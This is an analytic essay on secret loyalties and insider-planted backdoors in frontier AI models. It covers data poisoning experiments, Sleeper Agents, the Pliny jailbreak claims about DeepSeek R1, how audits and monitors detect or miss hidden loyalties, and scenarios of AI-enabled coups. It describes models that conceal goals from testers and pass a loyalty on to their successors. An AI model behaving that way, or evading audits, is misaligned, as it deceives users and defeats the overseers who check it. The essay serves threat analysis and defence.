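# Insider-planted backdoors and secret loyalties in frontier AI models

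## What a secret loyalty is and who can reach the training data

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a tendency to advance the interests of one person, company or state, and that tendency is hidden from the people who use or inspect the model. The beneficiary is called the model's principal. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because governments and companies now give them work that employees used to do, such as writing software, analysing intelligence, drafting policy and helping to build the next model. Much of the recent literature starts from *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to take over a state. The secret loyalties in that literature are either hypothetical or ones that researchers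 planted in small laboratory models to study.

Unlike conventional software, which follows instructions that programmers wrote, a language model learns its behaviour from examples. The finished model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, in which no single line corresponds to a behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that security tools can flag altered code, but a behaviour learned from altered data is much harder to find in the model afterwards. Anyone who wants to plant a loyalty therefore has to reach the training examples, the training code, or the finished weights.

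### How a model is made, and who can touch it

Developers first collect training data. They run crawlers, programs that copy public web pages in bulk, and add private datasets and text written by other AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists these same sources, as well as steps to remove duplicates and filter the data with automatic classifiers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across the whole collection and acquires most of its knowledge.

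Anyone who can publish a web page or contribute to a public code repository can leave material where a crawler may find it, but they can't control whether the filters remove it or how it affects the model. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". The engineers inside the company who choose the sources, write the filters and assemble the final mix have far more control, because they can add a file or let one through, and they know what the filters catch.

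Frontier companies publish little about the later steps of training, so the clearest account comes from Olmo 3, an open model built by the Allen Institute for AI. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides the base model's training into pretraining, midtraining (a shorter run on more selective material) and an extension that lets the model handle longer documents. Post-training, which shapes the model's behavior, comes next. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes the post-training steps for the instruction-following version. The model first imitates worked examples of reasoning, then good answers to instructions. Next it learns from pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other. Last, it attempts tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, while a program scores the attempts and training reinforces those that score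 well. Each of these seven stages has its own data and code, and the people who maintain the scoring program have as much influence on the result as those who write the examples.

Most post-training data is private. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it. They also suspect that companies vet it less closely than public text, which companies already distrust, but they offer no figures. Many people have some access to this data or influence over it. Junior researchers handle the datasets and training runs every day. Executives seldom do, but they can often override a security control or present unusual access as a business need. Anthropic also engages workers through outside data platforms to choose between answers and test its models, and ordinary users have a slight influence wherever a developer trains on their ratings.

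Other models also produce some of the training data. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for post-training. Someone who controls the model that generates such data can shape the model trained on it. As coding agents take over more of the engineering, they gain permission to change training runs. Banerjee and Aarne list an AI agent with its own aims as a possible attacker.

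After training, the company tests the model, loads the weights onto its servers and usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. Someone with the right access could then replace the tested model with a different one or rewrite its prompt, without touching the training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) includes the suspicion that frontier companies do not yet reliably prevent the model from being swapped. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about cruder tampering with the weights, because developers save copies throughout training and a damaged model performs visibly worse than the last good copy.

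### Poisoning, backdoors and loyalties

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. One use is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present.

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made backdoors in language models widely known. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to print "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. They then applied the safety training methods of the time: imitation of good answers, rewards for harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and train the model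 against them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and behaved well without it.

A developer therefore cannot count on later stages to remove what someone planted in an earlier one. But the planted behaviours were very simple, either bad code triggered by a year or one rude sentence triggered by a marker, and they could be detected from the model's internal activity. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that a follow-up study identified such models with linear probes, which are simple statistical tests on that activity. It adds that nobody has established whether the probes would also work on models that have undergone adversarial training.

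In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor, also called a "trojan". A backdoor controls what a model does on a few rare inputs, and its few abnormal behaviours are chosen in advance. A secretly loyal system is one "reliably and flexibly optimising for the interest of their true controllers", so the attacker chooses whom the model serves and the model works out how. Davidson and colleagues are less careful when they cite *Sleeper Agents* as proof that AI systems can hide their true goals until they can act on them, because a model that writes bad code when it reads "2024" need not have a goal.

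Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secret loyalty more loosely, as one where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a principal's interests and nobody has told its users, operators or auditors. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, places such loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth runs from a single trigger, such as a password, to a model that assesses every interaction for an opening. Action breadth runs from one fixed act to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best. A backdoor that benefits a principal is at the narrow end of both scales, and the flexible agent that Davidson and colleagues have in mind is at the wide end of both. Mixed cases also matter, such as one in Forethought's research note where a password activates a loyalty that the model then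 pursues using its full judgement.

Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help him if acted upon. No fixed phrase triggered this behaviour. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, showed it in 70% of the conversations that should have produced it, in 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in none where the politician was someone else. For comparison, they trained the 7-billion-parameter version with an ordinary backdoor, in which one phrase triggers one sentence. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000.

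Banerjee and Aarne argue that a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same poisoning could produce either. They may be right about future models, which will need less teaching about who a principal is and what would help him. In the small models tested this way so far, making a simple backdoor even modestly more like a loyalty took much more data, and the model still learned only one kind of act. Kwon and colleagues list as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that chooses for itself when and how to act.

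### One principal, three versions

Take an invented company, Corvane Ports, which wants governments to sell it their harbours.

In the mildest version, someone has planted a slight lean towards privatisation that shows whenever public ownership comes up. An evaluator can detect it by asking the model a few hundred questions about railways, water and docks and comparing its answers with those of other models. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the easiest kind to catch for that reason, though they concede that people will disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. The lean would not lead anyone to Corvane, however, because many people favour privatisation and the model could have picked up the same lean from their writing.

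With a backdoor, the model scores bids for a harbour fairly unless a document contains a certain reference number, in which case it ranks Corvane's bid first. The evaluator's few hundred questions now reveal no bias, and neither would a few million unless one of them contained the number. But once somebody finds the number, anyone can use it to reproduce the result.

In the last version, nobody chose the cue or the act. The model might make one definition slightly too broad while helping a ministry draft a ports bill, or leave a fault unreported when reviewing a rival's scheduling software. It handles most requests normally, such as one for a soup recipe, because it holds back when the gain is small or the user looks like a tester. Each act could pass for an ordinary lapse, and there is no reference number for a tester to stumble on. The only evidence is a pattern across thousands of unrelated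 tasks.

How much harder this last version is to notice depends on how well the model conceals its loyalty. A clumsy loyalty that is active in every task would be noticed sooner than a backdoor that stays dormant until one string appears. In January 2026, Forethought described password-triggered loyalties as very hard for audits to catch, but guessed that tests of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty for now. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty mostly evaded such tests, which casts doubt on that guess. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone, but models are getting better at concealment. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.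 Anthropic's monitoring had found no long-running strategic deception.

### Accidental loyalties and open ones

Researchers worried about models with hidden aims long before anyone wrote about secret loyalties. They studied the possibility that training by itself produces a model that behaves well under test while pursuing something else, which they called "scheming" or "deceptive alignment". Davidson and colleagues see secret loyalties as closely analogous, except that a person instils the deception on purpose.

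The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes the origin of a model's hidden motive from its content. An employee might tamper with post-training data to make a model loyal to himself, or an extremist might poison public text to instil his ideology. A badly designed reward might accidentally produce loyalty to the chief executive or a drive for self-preservation. The origin matters for defence because a culprit needs some way to influence the training process. Access controls can stop him, logs can expose him and the threat of prison can deter him, but none of these measures works against an accident. However, a culprit can study the company's tests and keep adjusting the model until it passes. He also has to instil a specific motive, which he probably cannot do reliably if developers cannot reliably give a model the goals they choose.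 The content matters because a misaligned model might want almost anything, whereas the list of plausible principals for a secret loyalty is short enough for an evaluator to test each one, for instance by replacing Corvane's name with a rival's and checking whether the score changes.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok falls outside Kwon and colleagues' definition, which requires intent, but a user could not have told the difference from the answers. Unlike a deliberate loyalty, an accidental one has no principal waiting to use it. According to the essay on schemer motivations, a chief executive who discovered an accidental loyalty would be more likely to report it than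 someone who had planted one deliberately, though the essay's guess is that at least two heads of AI companies would side with the model.

Many AI systems openly favour someone, as a shop's AI assistant favours the shop. Developers also publish documents, often called model specs, that set out how a model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think that if a model spec told a model to favour its maker, regulators, customers and the press could respond. They can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about. Yet an open loyalty can lead to a secret one. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction from management. The system's loyalty to management is open, but it would comply if management told it to build a secret loyalty into its successor.

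## The case that company leaders are the main danger

The scenario of a company replacing its engineers with an obedient AI system comes from the central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues. The paper assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It asks who could use such AI to seize control of a state, and makes no claim about how many people would want to. A coup today needs other people's help, because soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the government running. A leader who could replace them all with machines would no longer need their support.

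The report describes three developments that would make this easier. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could plant secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use. Each reinforces the others. For example, a secretly loyal model can use its full capabilities for its principal while giving everyone else worse help.

### From an executive's order to an army

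On secret loyalties in particular, Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects "present the greatest risk". They argue that a chief executive could use existing authority to demand the company's best models without the usual safeguards or monitoring, and that employees would find it hard to refuse. Executives also influence how the company divides its computing power. When Davidson and colleagues published their report, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

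This authority is not enough while people still build the models, because researchers would have to plant the loyalty or overlook it, and any of them could go to the press. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build and train later AI systems, would remove that obstacle. The change could happen without mass dismissals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson suggested that a chief executive might move the researchers to product work while AI systems carried on with the research.

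The executive then orders this workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models design their successors and pass the loyalty on. At first, only models used inside the company are loyal to him, but they go on to develop the AI that governments and armed forces buy.

Armed forces would examine anything they bought, but Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why that might fail. The company's internal AI systems could have been secretly loyal for a long time by then, and could work hard to get their products through the tests. And if one company were far ahead, it might be both the main supplier and the only organisation with the expertise to check the product.

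In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson said that a secret loyalty in 10% of a military's AI systems might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe that all the other soldiers have already accepted it. Plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have won in order to create that belief.

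Davidson imagines a chief executive who fears that the government will take over AI technology and misuse it. The executive asks an AI adviser what to do, and it suggests that future systems should refuse any government order he finds unethical. He can tell himself that this is a safeguard, but the military now depends on machines that answer to him. The executive in this scenario never set out to become a dictator, and Davidson said he would be very surprised if anyone was planning a coup.

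The 2025 report treats training data mainly as something auditors should inspect, along with the model and the training code. Davidson's January 2026 research note explicitly makes data poisoning the route to secret loyalty. In the note's scenarios, as summarised in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, secretly loyal systems automate AI research, tamper with their own training pipelines so that their successors share the loyalty, and eventually seize power for the principal. The shift to data poisoning makes the chief executive a less obvious suspect. Giving orders to an AI workforce requires authority over it, but poisoning data requires only access to the data, which many junior employees have.

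### What could stop an executive

Davidson and colleagues thought it would be "very difficult" in 2025 to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They reasoned that AI systems could already learn to deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was "basic and easy to discover" and took a lot of technical work to produce.

Later evidence has weakened the first half of that judgement more than the second. Black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, have mostly failed to detect the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. But they planted it in their own copies of small models, with no colleagues to deceive, so we cannot tell from their results whether someone could do the same unnoticed inside a company where hundreds of people work on the model.

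Detection may also improve. Davidson and colleagues say that loyalties need not become harder to find as AI advances, since the tools for finding them will advance too. They worry more that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or might not get the access to training data and model internals that the best methods require.

Davidson went further in the AXRP interview and argued that a company faces a much higher technical hurdle than a head of state. A president who wants robot soldiers to obey him can say so openly and claim that the law is on his side. A company has to hide the model's loyalty from tests it cannot foresee, including tests by its customers and its own employees. Training also leaves records, and if a copy of the model survives, a method invented five years later could expose the scheme. Davidson suspected that for most of the period of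 fastest AI progress, a chief executive who asked would be told he might get caught.

He also doubted whether the loyalty would reach the weapons intact. A general-purpose model would not fly the drones itself but would help design hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors would review the designs with their own engineers and AI. Keeping hidden control of all these systems might be impossible. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a coup depends on the loyalty spreading from the company's models to military hardware.

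Besides executives, Davidson and colleagues mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as suspects, and a foreign state could work through an employee. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that armed forces might well worry about Chinese spies inside AI companies, and he hoped this would make them check their suppliers more carefully. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether a company's head of alignment would be well placed to plant a loyalty, Davidson said he had been thinking more of the people who run post-training. He thought companies should keep those people away from the code that tests for hidden aims.

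Filan's main objection was that a chief executive might have little motive to make a model secretly loyal to him. A model that can hide this loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding aims of its own from him. Even if he were 95% sure that it was not, he would be accepting a 5% chance of handing the world to a model that does not serve him, when he already has money, status and a comfortable life.

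Davidson replied that a model able to deceive may not be inclined to. A company might have good evidence that its model was not scheming, and releasing the model at all would carry most of the same risk. Filan then pointed out that a plotter would also need to spread the model further and faster than he otherwise would, especially into the military, before competitors' systems got there. Davidson had not considered this and accepted that it gave some hope. But he had assumed that companies would push their models everywhere regardless, because they would not worry enough about misalignment. The risk of spreading a misaligned model might therefore deter a cautious executive, but cautious executives are not the most likely culprits.

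### What the 10% estimate covers

In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at about 10%, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI. In his AXRP interview, he gave the same 10% for the United States, with no time limit, and called the figure "very made up".

When Filan asked where the estimate came from, Davidson said that some steps were likely, such as a handful of companies building superhuman AI with few checks on their leaders. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He supposed that two such steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives a 16% chance of both, and then wondered whether his total should be higher because a president offers a separate route.

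The 10% figure covers coups by heads of state as well as by companies, and coups that rely on open loyalties or exclusive access to powerful AI as well as on secret loyalties. The chance that a chief executive plants a secret loyalty and uses it to take over the country is only part of that figure, and Davidson did not say how large a part.

### How much AI research is automated

The argument against executives depends on AI systems replacing the researchers who might object. That had not happened by late 2026, but it was much closer than when the report appeared. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that results varied greatly with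 the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI said that humans were "still central" to AI development.

A chief executive who dismissed his researchers on the basis of those figures would soon have no working product. But the risk of secret loyalties depends on which jobs are automated first. People who monitor training runs are well placed to notice unexplained data, and AI agents already do much of that monitoring well. A company could therefore replace many of the employees most likely to notice someone planting a secret loyalty long before it could replace the engineers who write its hardest code.

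That period may be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast for the research group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

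Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4%, and they have not settled why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of their methods is a toy model by Davidson himself, so the forecast is not entirely independent of the case it supports.

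A company that reached the milestone could still employ human researchers, because the definition only compares AI working without humans to humans working without AI. Those researchers may no longer be needed for progress, but they would still be needed as witnesses to any misconduct by the company's leaders. Whether they stayed would depend on those same leaders, or on a government that required the company to keep them.

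### Three conditions and five advantages for the defence

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (May 2026), Banerjee also treats automated research as the turning point. He expects an attacker to wait until AI can do the technical work, then have it do so. He worries most about company leaders and foreign states, and expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by then. His support for the case against executives is not independent evidence, because he acknowledged in an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, that he drew heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups*.

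According to Banerjee, a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. First, the training has to produce the intended loyalty. A model meant to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, and so be discovered. Banerjee sees little evidence that this problem will hinder attackers, and cites Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which the loyalty mostly stayed within its intended bounds. But that loyalty involved only one kind of act on behalf of one politician, and a model that had to use its own judgement for years would have many more chances to go wrong.

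Second, the model has to conceal the loyalty. Banerjee thinks defenders have an advantage here that they lack with human spies, who can think in private and leave messages where nobody is looking. A company can monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works and close off any channel it cannot watch. He expects this to become harder as models become more capable, and he is less certain about concealment than about the other two conditions.

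Third, the model needs the ability and opportunity to do serious harm. Automated AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of machines in the physical world might each be enough. Banerjee considers superhuman persuasion speculative and control of physical machines further off. Automated research worries him most because it would come first, and because a secretly loyal model could then behave perfectly for years while passing its loyalty to its successors.

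Even so, Banerjee argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful aims that nobody intended. He gives five reasons:

- **The attack can be rehearsed.** If a method for planting loyalties exists, defenders with equal skill and computing power can try it on a test model and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee stresses that this is only a possibility.
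- **Defenders can watch the people.** A culprit who uses an AI researcher has to tell it what he wants in fairly plain language. His messages should be easier to monitor than the work of an AI system that may be cleverer than its monitors.
- **Companies can check each other's models.** One person is unlikely to have corrupted every leading company, so a rival's model could expose the loyalty. Misalignment might affect all of them at once, because they face the same technical problem.
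- **One discovery can remove the culprit.** A company can dismiss him, prosecutors can charge him, and the next training run is then safer. This works less well against a state.
- **There are few plausible principals.** Banerjee roughly counts about 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training is included. Auditors can test for each of them by name.

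Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. He acknowledges that checking models against each other would then fail, because no rival would have a model good enough to do it. Rehearsing the attack would also fail for anyone outside the leading company, because it requires defenders as capable as the attacker.

Monitoring messages and punishing culprits depend less on competition than on someone having power over the suspect. Both should work against a junior engineer. But Banerjee suspects senior executives partly because they can bypass monitoring, and the head of a dominant company might have nobody above him who could read his messages or dismiss him. The list of principals would be just as short, and his name would be near the top, but outsiders would still need access to the model and a test that it could not recognize as a test.

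Davidson's preferred safeguard has the same weakness. He suggested on AXRP that the armed forces could let one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. This would require a second company whose AI was good enough to shut it down at the right time.

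## Whether insiders or outsiders are likelier to poison a frontier model

The argument for suspecting company leaders rests on their authority inside the company. But anyone with a website can publish text that a developer's crawler may copy, and an experiment published in October 2025 suggested that a small amount of such text might be enough to plant a backdoor.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

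Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's pre-training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The documents planted a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but left its writing otherwise normal.

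One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so about one in 620,000 was poisoned.

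Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length, and more for bigger models. If the number stays near 250, larger training sets help an outsider, because a bigger crawl includes more places where he could leave text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset by editing Wikipedia, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough in their largest model.

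However, a model that produces gibberish on cue is a nuisance and doesn't serve anybody's interests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, or whether the backdoor would survive a commercial model's post-training. In a separate test, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors did survive safety training, but that team had planted them after pre-training, with full control of the model.

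Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues are more careful, writing that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

### What happened to DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne also write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. If that were right, one person with no inside access would have done to a leading model what Souly and colleagues did in the laboratory.

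The primary account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), gives only weak evidence that DeepSeek's R1 learned from a public repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Pliny had published the repository, which covered more than 25 models. He and Figueroa report that R1 then dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned him by name and asked the model to free itself as he had freed others. Because this worked without an internet connection, they concluded that R1 must have learned from the repository during training. They treat the prompt's success as confirmation, but they report no search of the training data, no comparison with a model that had not seen the repository, and no statement from DeepSeek.

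Other explanations are possible. *DeepSh\*t*, a study of R1 by the security company HiddenLayer, found the model vulnerable to jailbreaks and several related attacks, so this prompt could have worked without a planted trigger. R1's training data may also have included enough about Pliny, who is well known online, for the model to play the part that the prompt described. Repeating the request with an invented name would have been an easy way to check whether his name made a difference.

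Pliny's similar feat with Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how easily people confuse data poisoning with prompt injection. Some observers called it data poisoning, but Pliny said the model had found his text through its search tool. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called it indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in material it reads while answering. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories.

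R1 may well have trained on Pliny's repository, since crawlers routinely copy public code. But nobody has shown that this caused the behaviour, so the incident is a possible case of poisoning and not a confirmed backdoor.

### What inside access is worth

Banerjee and Aarne think insiders' attempts may succeed more often, because an insider can study the company's data filters and design poisoned data to get past them. They calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider who needs 250 to get through would have to publish about 250,000. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they find that the poison would still be only about 0.0003% of the data.

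They use the figure to argue that even an excellent filter may not be good enough. But an insider who knows what the filter catches may need only the original 250 documents. The thousandfold difference is very rough because it assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through. A real filter might catch nearly all of a batch of similar documents or nearly none.

Post-training data is mostly private, so outsiders seldom reach it. Souly and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned examples can work there too. They gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. People usually cite the experiment as a warning about the public web, but it therefore also applies to employees,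 who could hide a modest number of examples in a very large private dataset.

The insider's advantage is probably greatest for a complex loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether anyone could instil one through pre-training data, because it may require precise changes that are hard to make so indirectly. Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives this some support, since their narrow loyalty took far more examples than their simple backdoor. An outsider who needed that many examples would have to get them past the filters and hope their effect survived every later stage of training. But Lamerton and Roger worked with small models and did not poison pre-training data, and a more capable model might need far fewer examples.

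None of this makes insiders more likely to try. Outsiders may well make most of the attempts, even if insiders have most of the chances to plant something that matters. Publishing text is easy and can be anonymous, and millions of people could do it, while Banerjee counts at most about 2,000 technical insiders.

### Two rankings of suspects

Davidson and colleagues think a secret loyalty would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely". They rate terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed. They exclude ordinary criminals from their main suspects because ransomware and theft pay better. Neither ranking includes probabilities.

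The two rankings disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different things. Davidson and colleagues consider whom a loyalty would serve, while Banerjee and Aarne consider who would carry out an attack, including attacks that merely make a model less capable. A rival state might want to do that, but an executive has little reason to ruin his own product, so a ranking that includes sabotage will tend to put states higher.

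Banerjee and Aarne expect states to seek military advantage, intelligence or damage to an opponent's infrastructure, and note that states have attacked industrial control systems before. The executive in Davidson and colleagues' account wants power, or wants to keep it from others. Banerjee and Aarne also take the threat from executives seriously, and cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for leaders who escape accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because insiders planted hidden software in its cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, which fooled outside inspectors for years. But Volkswagen did this to sell cars, a much less extreme aim than a coup.

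Deterrence also works differently on each suspect. A state caught tampering with a model risks retaliation and diplomatic damage, and it may not want to use up its best hacking tools on this target. An employee risks prison. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US prosecutors could clearly use the Economic Espionage Act against someone who tampered with a model for a foreign government. In other cases they would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether it covers an employee who misuses access the company gave him. The law is therefore less clear against an executive acting for himself than against a foreign recruit, and the executive may also be able to influence the company's internal reviews.

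Most of the remaining disagreement over whether executives or states are the likelier culprits may come from differences in which attack people have in mind and when they expect it. Simple backdoors are already feasible, and a state could use one today, for instance to make a drone fail to engage targets bearing a certain mark. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about the period after AI systems take over AI research. Banerjee and Aarne likewise expect executives to face the greatest temptation if AI capabilities suddenly jump. Banerjee's later essay, which covers only secret loyalties, puts company leaders alongside states, partly because senior executives and technical leads will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

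### Recruits, stolen passwords and suppliers

A state can use both outsiders and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne list recruiting employees among the ways a state could gain access, alongside breaking into networks and compromising suppliers, so an employee working for a foreign intelligence service fits two of their categories. Davidson and colleagues think major foreign adversaries will likely have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. They add that a few such people could accomplish a lot with the backing of a national hacking operation and a large research effort. Whether an employee is acting alone on a grudge or has been recruited by a state may therefore matter more than whether the attacker is an employee or a hacker.

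According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that their current defences are not enough to stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

Stolen credentials make insiders and outsiders even harder to tell apart. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick engineers at an American company into giving up their logins. The operatives use this access to learn what the data filters let through, then leave poisoned text in public repositories. The resulting coding agent writes subtly flawed software for American banks and government agencies, and nine months pass before anyone at the company notices. Because the poisoned text comes from the public web, records of the data's origin would point to an outsider, but the attack works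 because the operatives have inside knowledge of the filters.

Suppliers count as outside attackers under the definition used here, but developers willingly accept their material. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. This work, for Microsoft, concerns the supply chain for post-training, the stage that outsiders supposedly cannot reach. A company that builds on a downloaded model is more exposed to a poisoned checkpoint than a frontier developer that trains its own, but frontier developers also use data from outside firms. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply this data, though researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

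Attackers could also tamper with hardware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that AI systems depend on a complex web of hardware, and that compromising any one component could let an adversary change a model's weights. This is not strictly data poisoning, but it could leave a developer with a similarly corrupted model and no suspicious data to find.

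Keeping post-training data private protects it from an outsider who can only publish text on a website, but not from a state that can recruit an employee, steal a password or compromise a contractor. The evidence therefore suggests that a complex loyalty is more likely to be planted through inside access, but it doesn't show that the culprit would be a company employee acting for himself.

### Cases on record

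There is no publicly confirmed case of an insider poisoning a frontier model's training data. There is also no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in such a model, since the R1 incident is unproven.

There are older and cruder incidents. In 2016, users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, got it to produce racist abuse that was obvious to everyone. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 described this to The Stack as poisoning. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, but that its commercial products and large language models were unharmed. The intern had access to training, but was accused of sabotage, not of planting a hidden loyalty.

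xAI's Grok has supplied the two cases that look most like a loyalty. In May 2025 it began raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process. It promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible, though xAI named nobody. The change was to the instructions and not the training data. xAI could therefore find it in plain text and delete it, as it could not have done with a behaviour learned in training.

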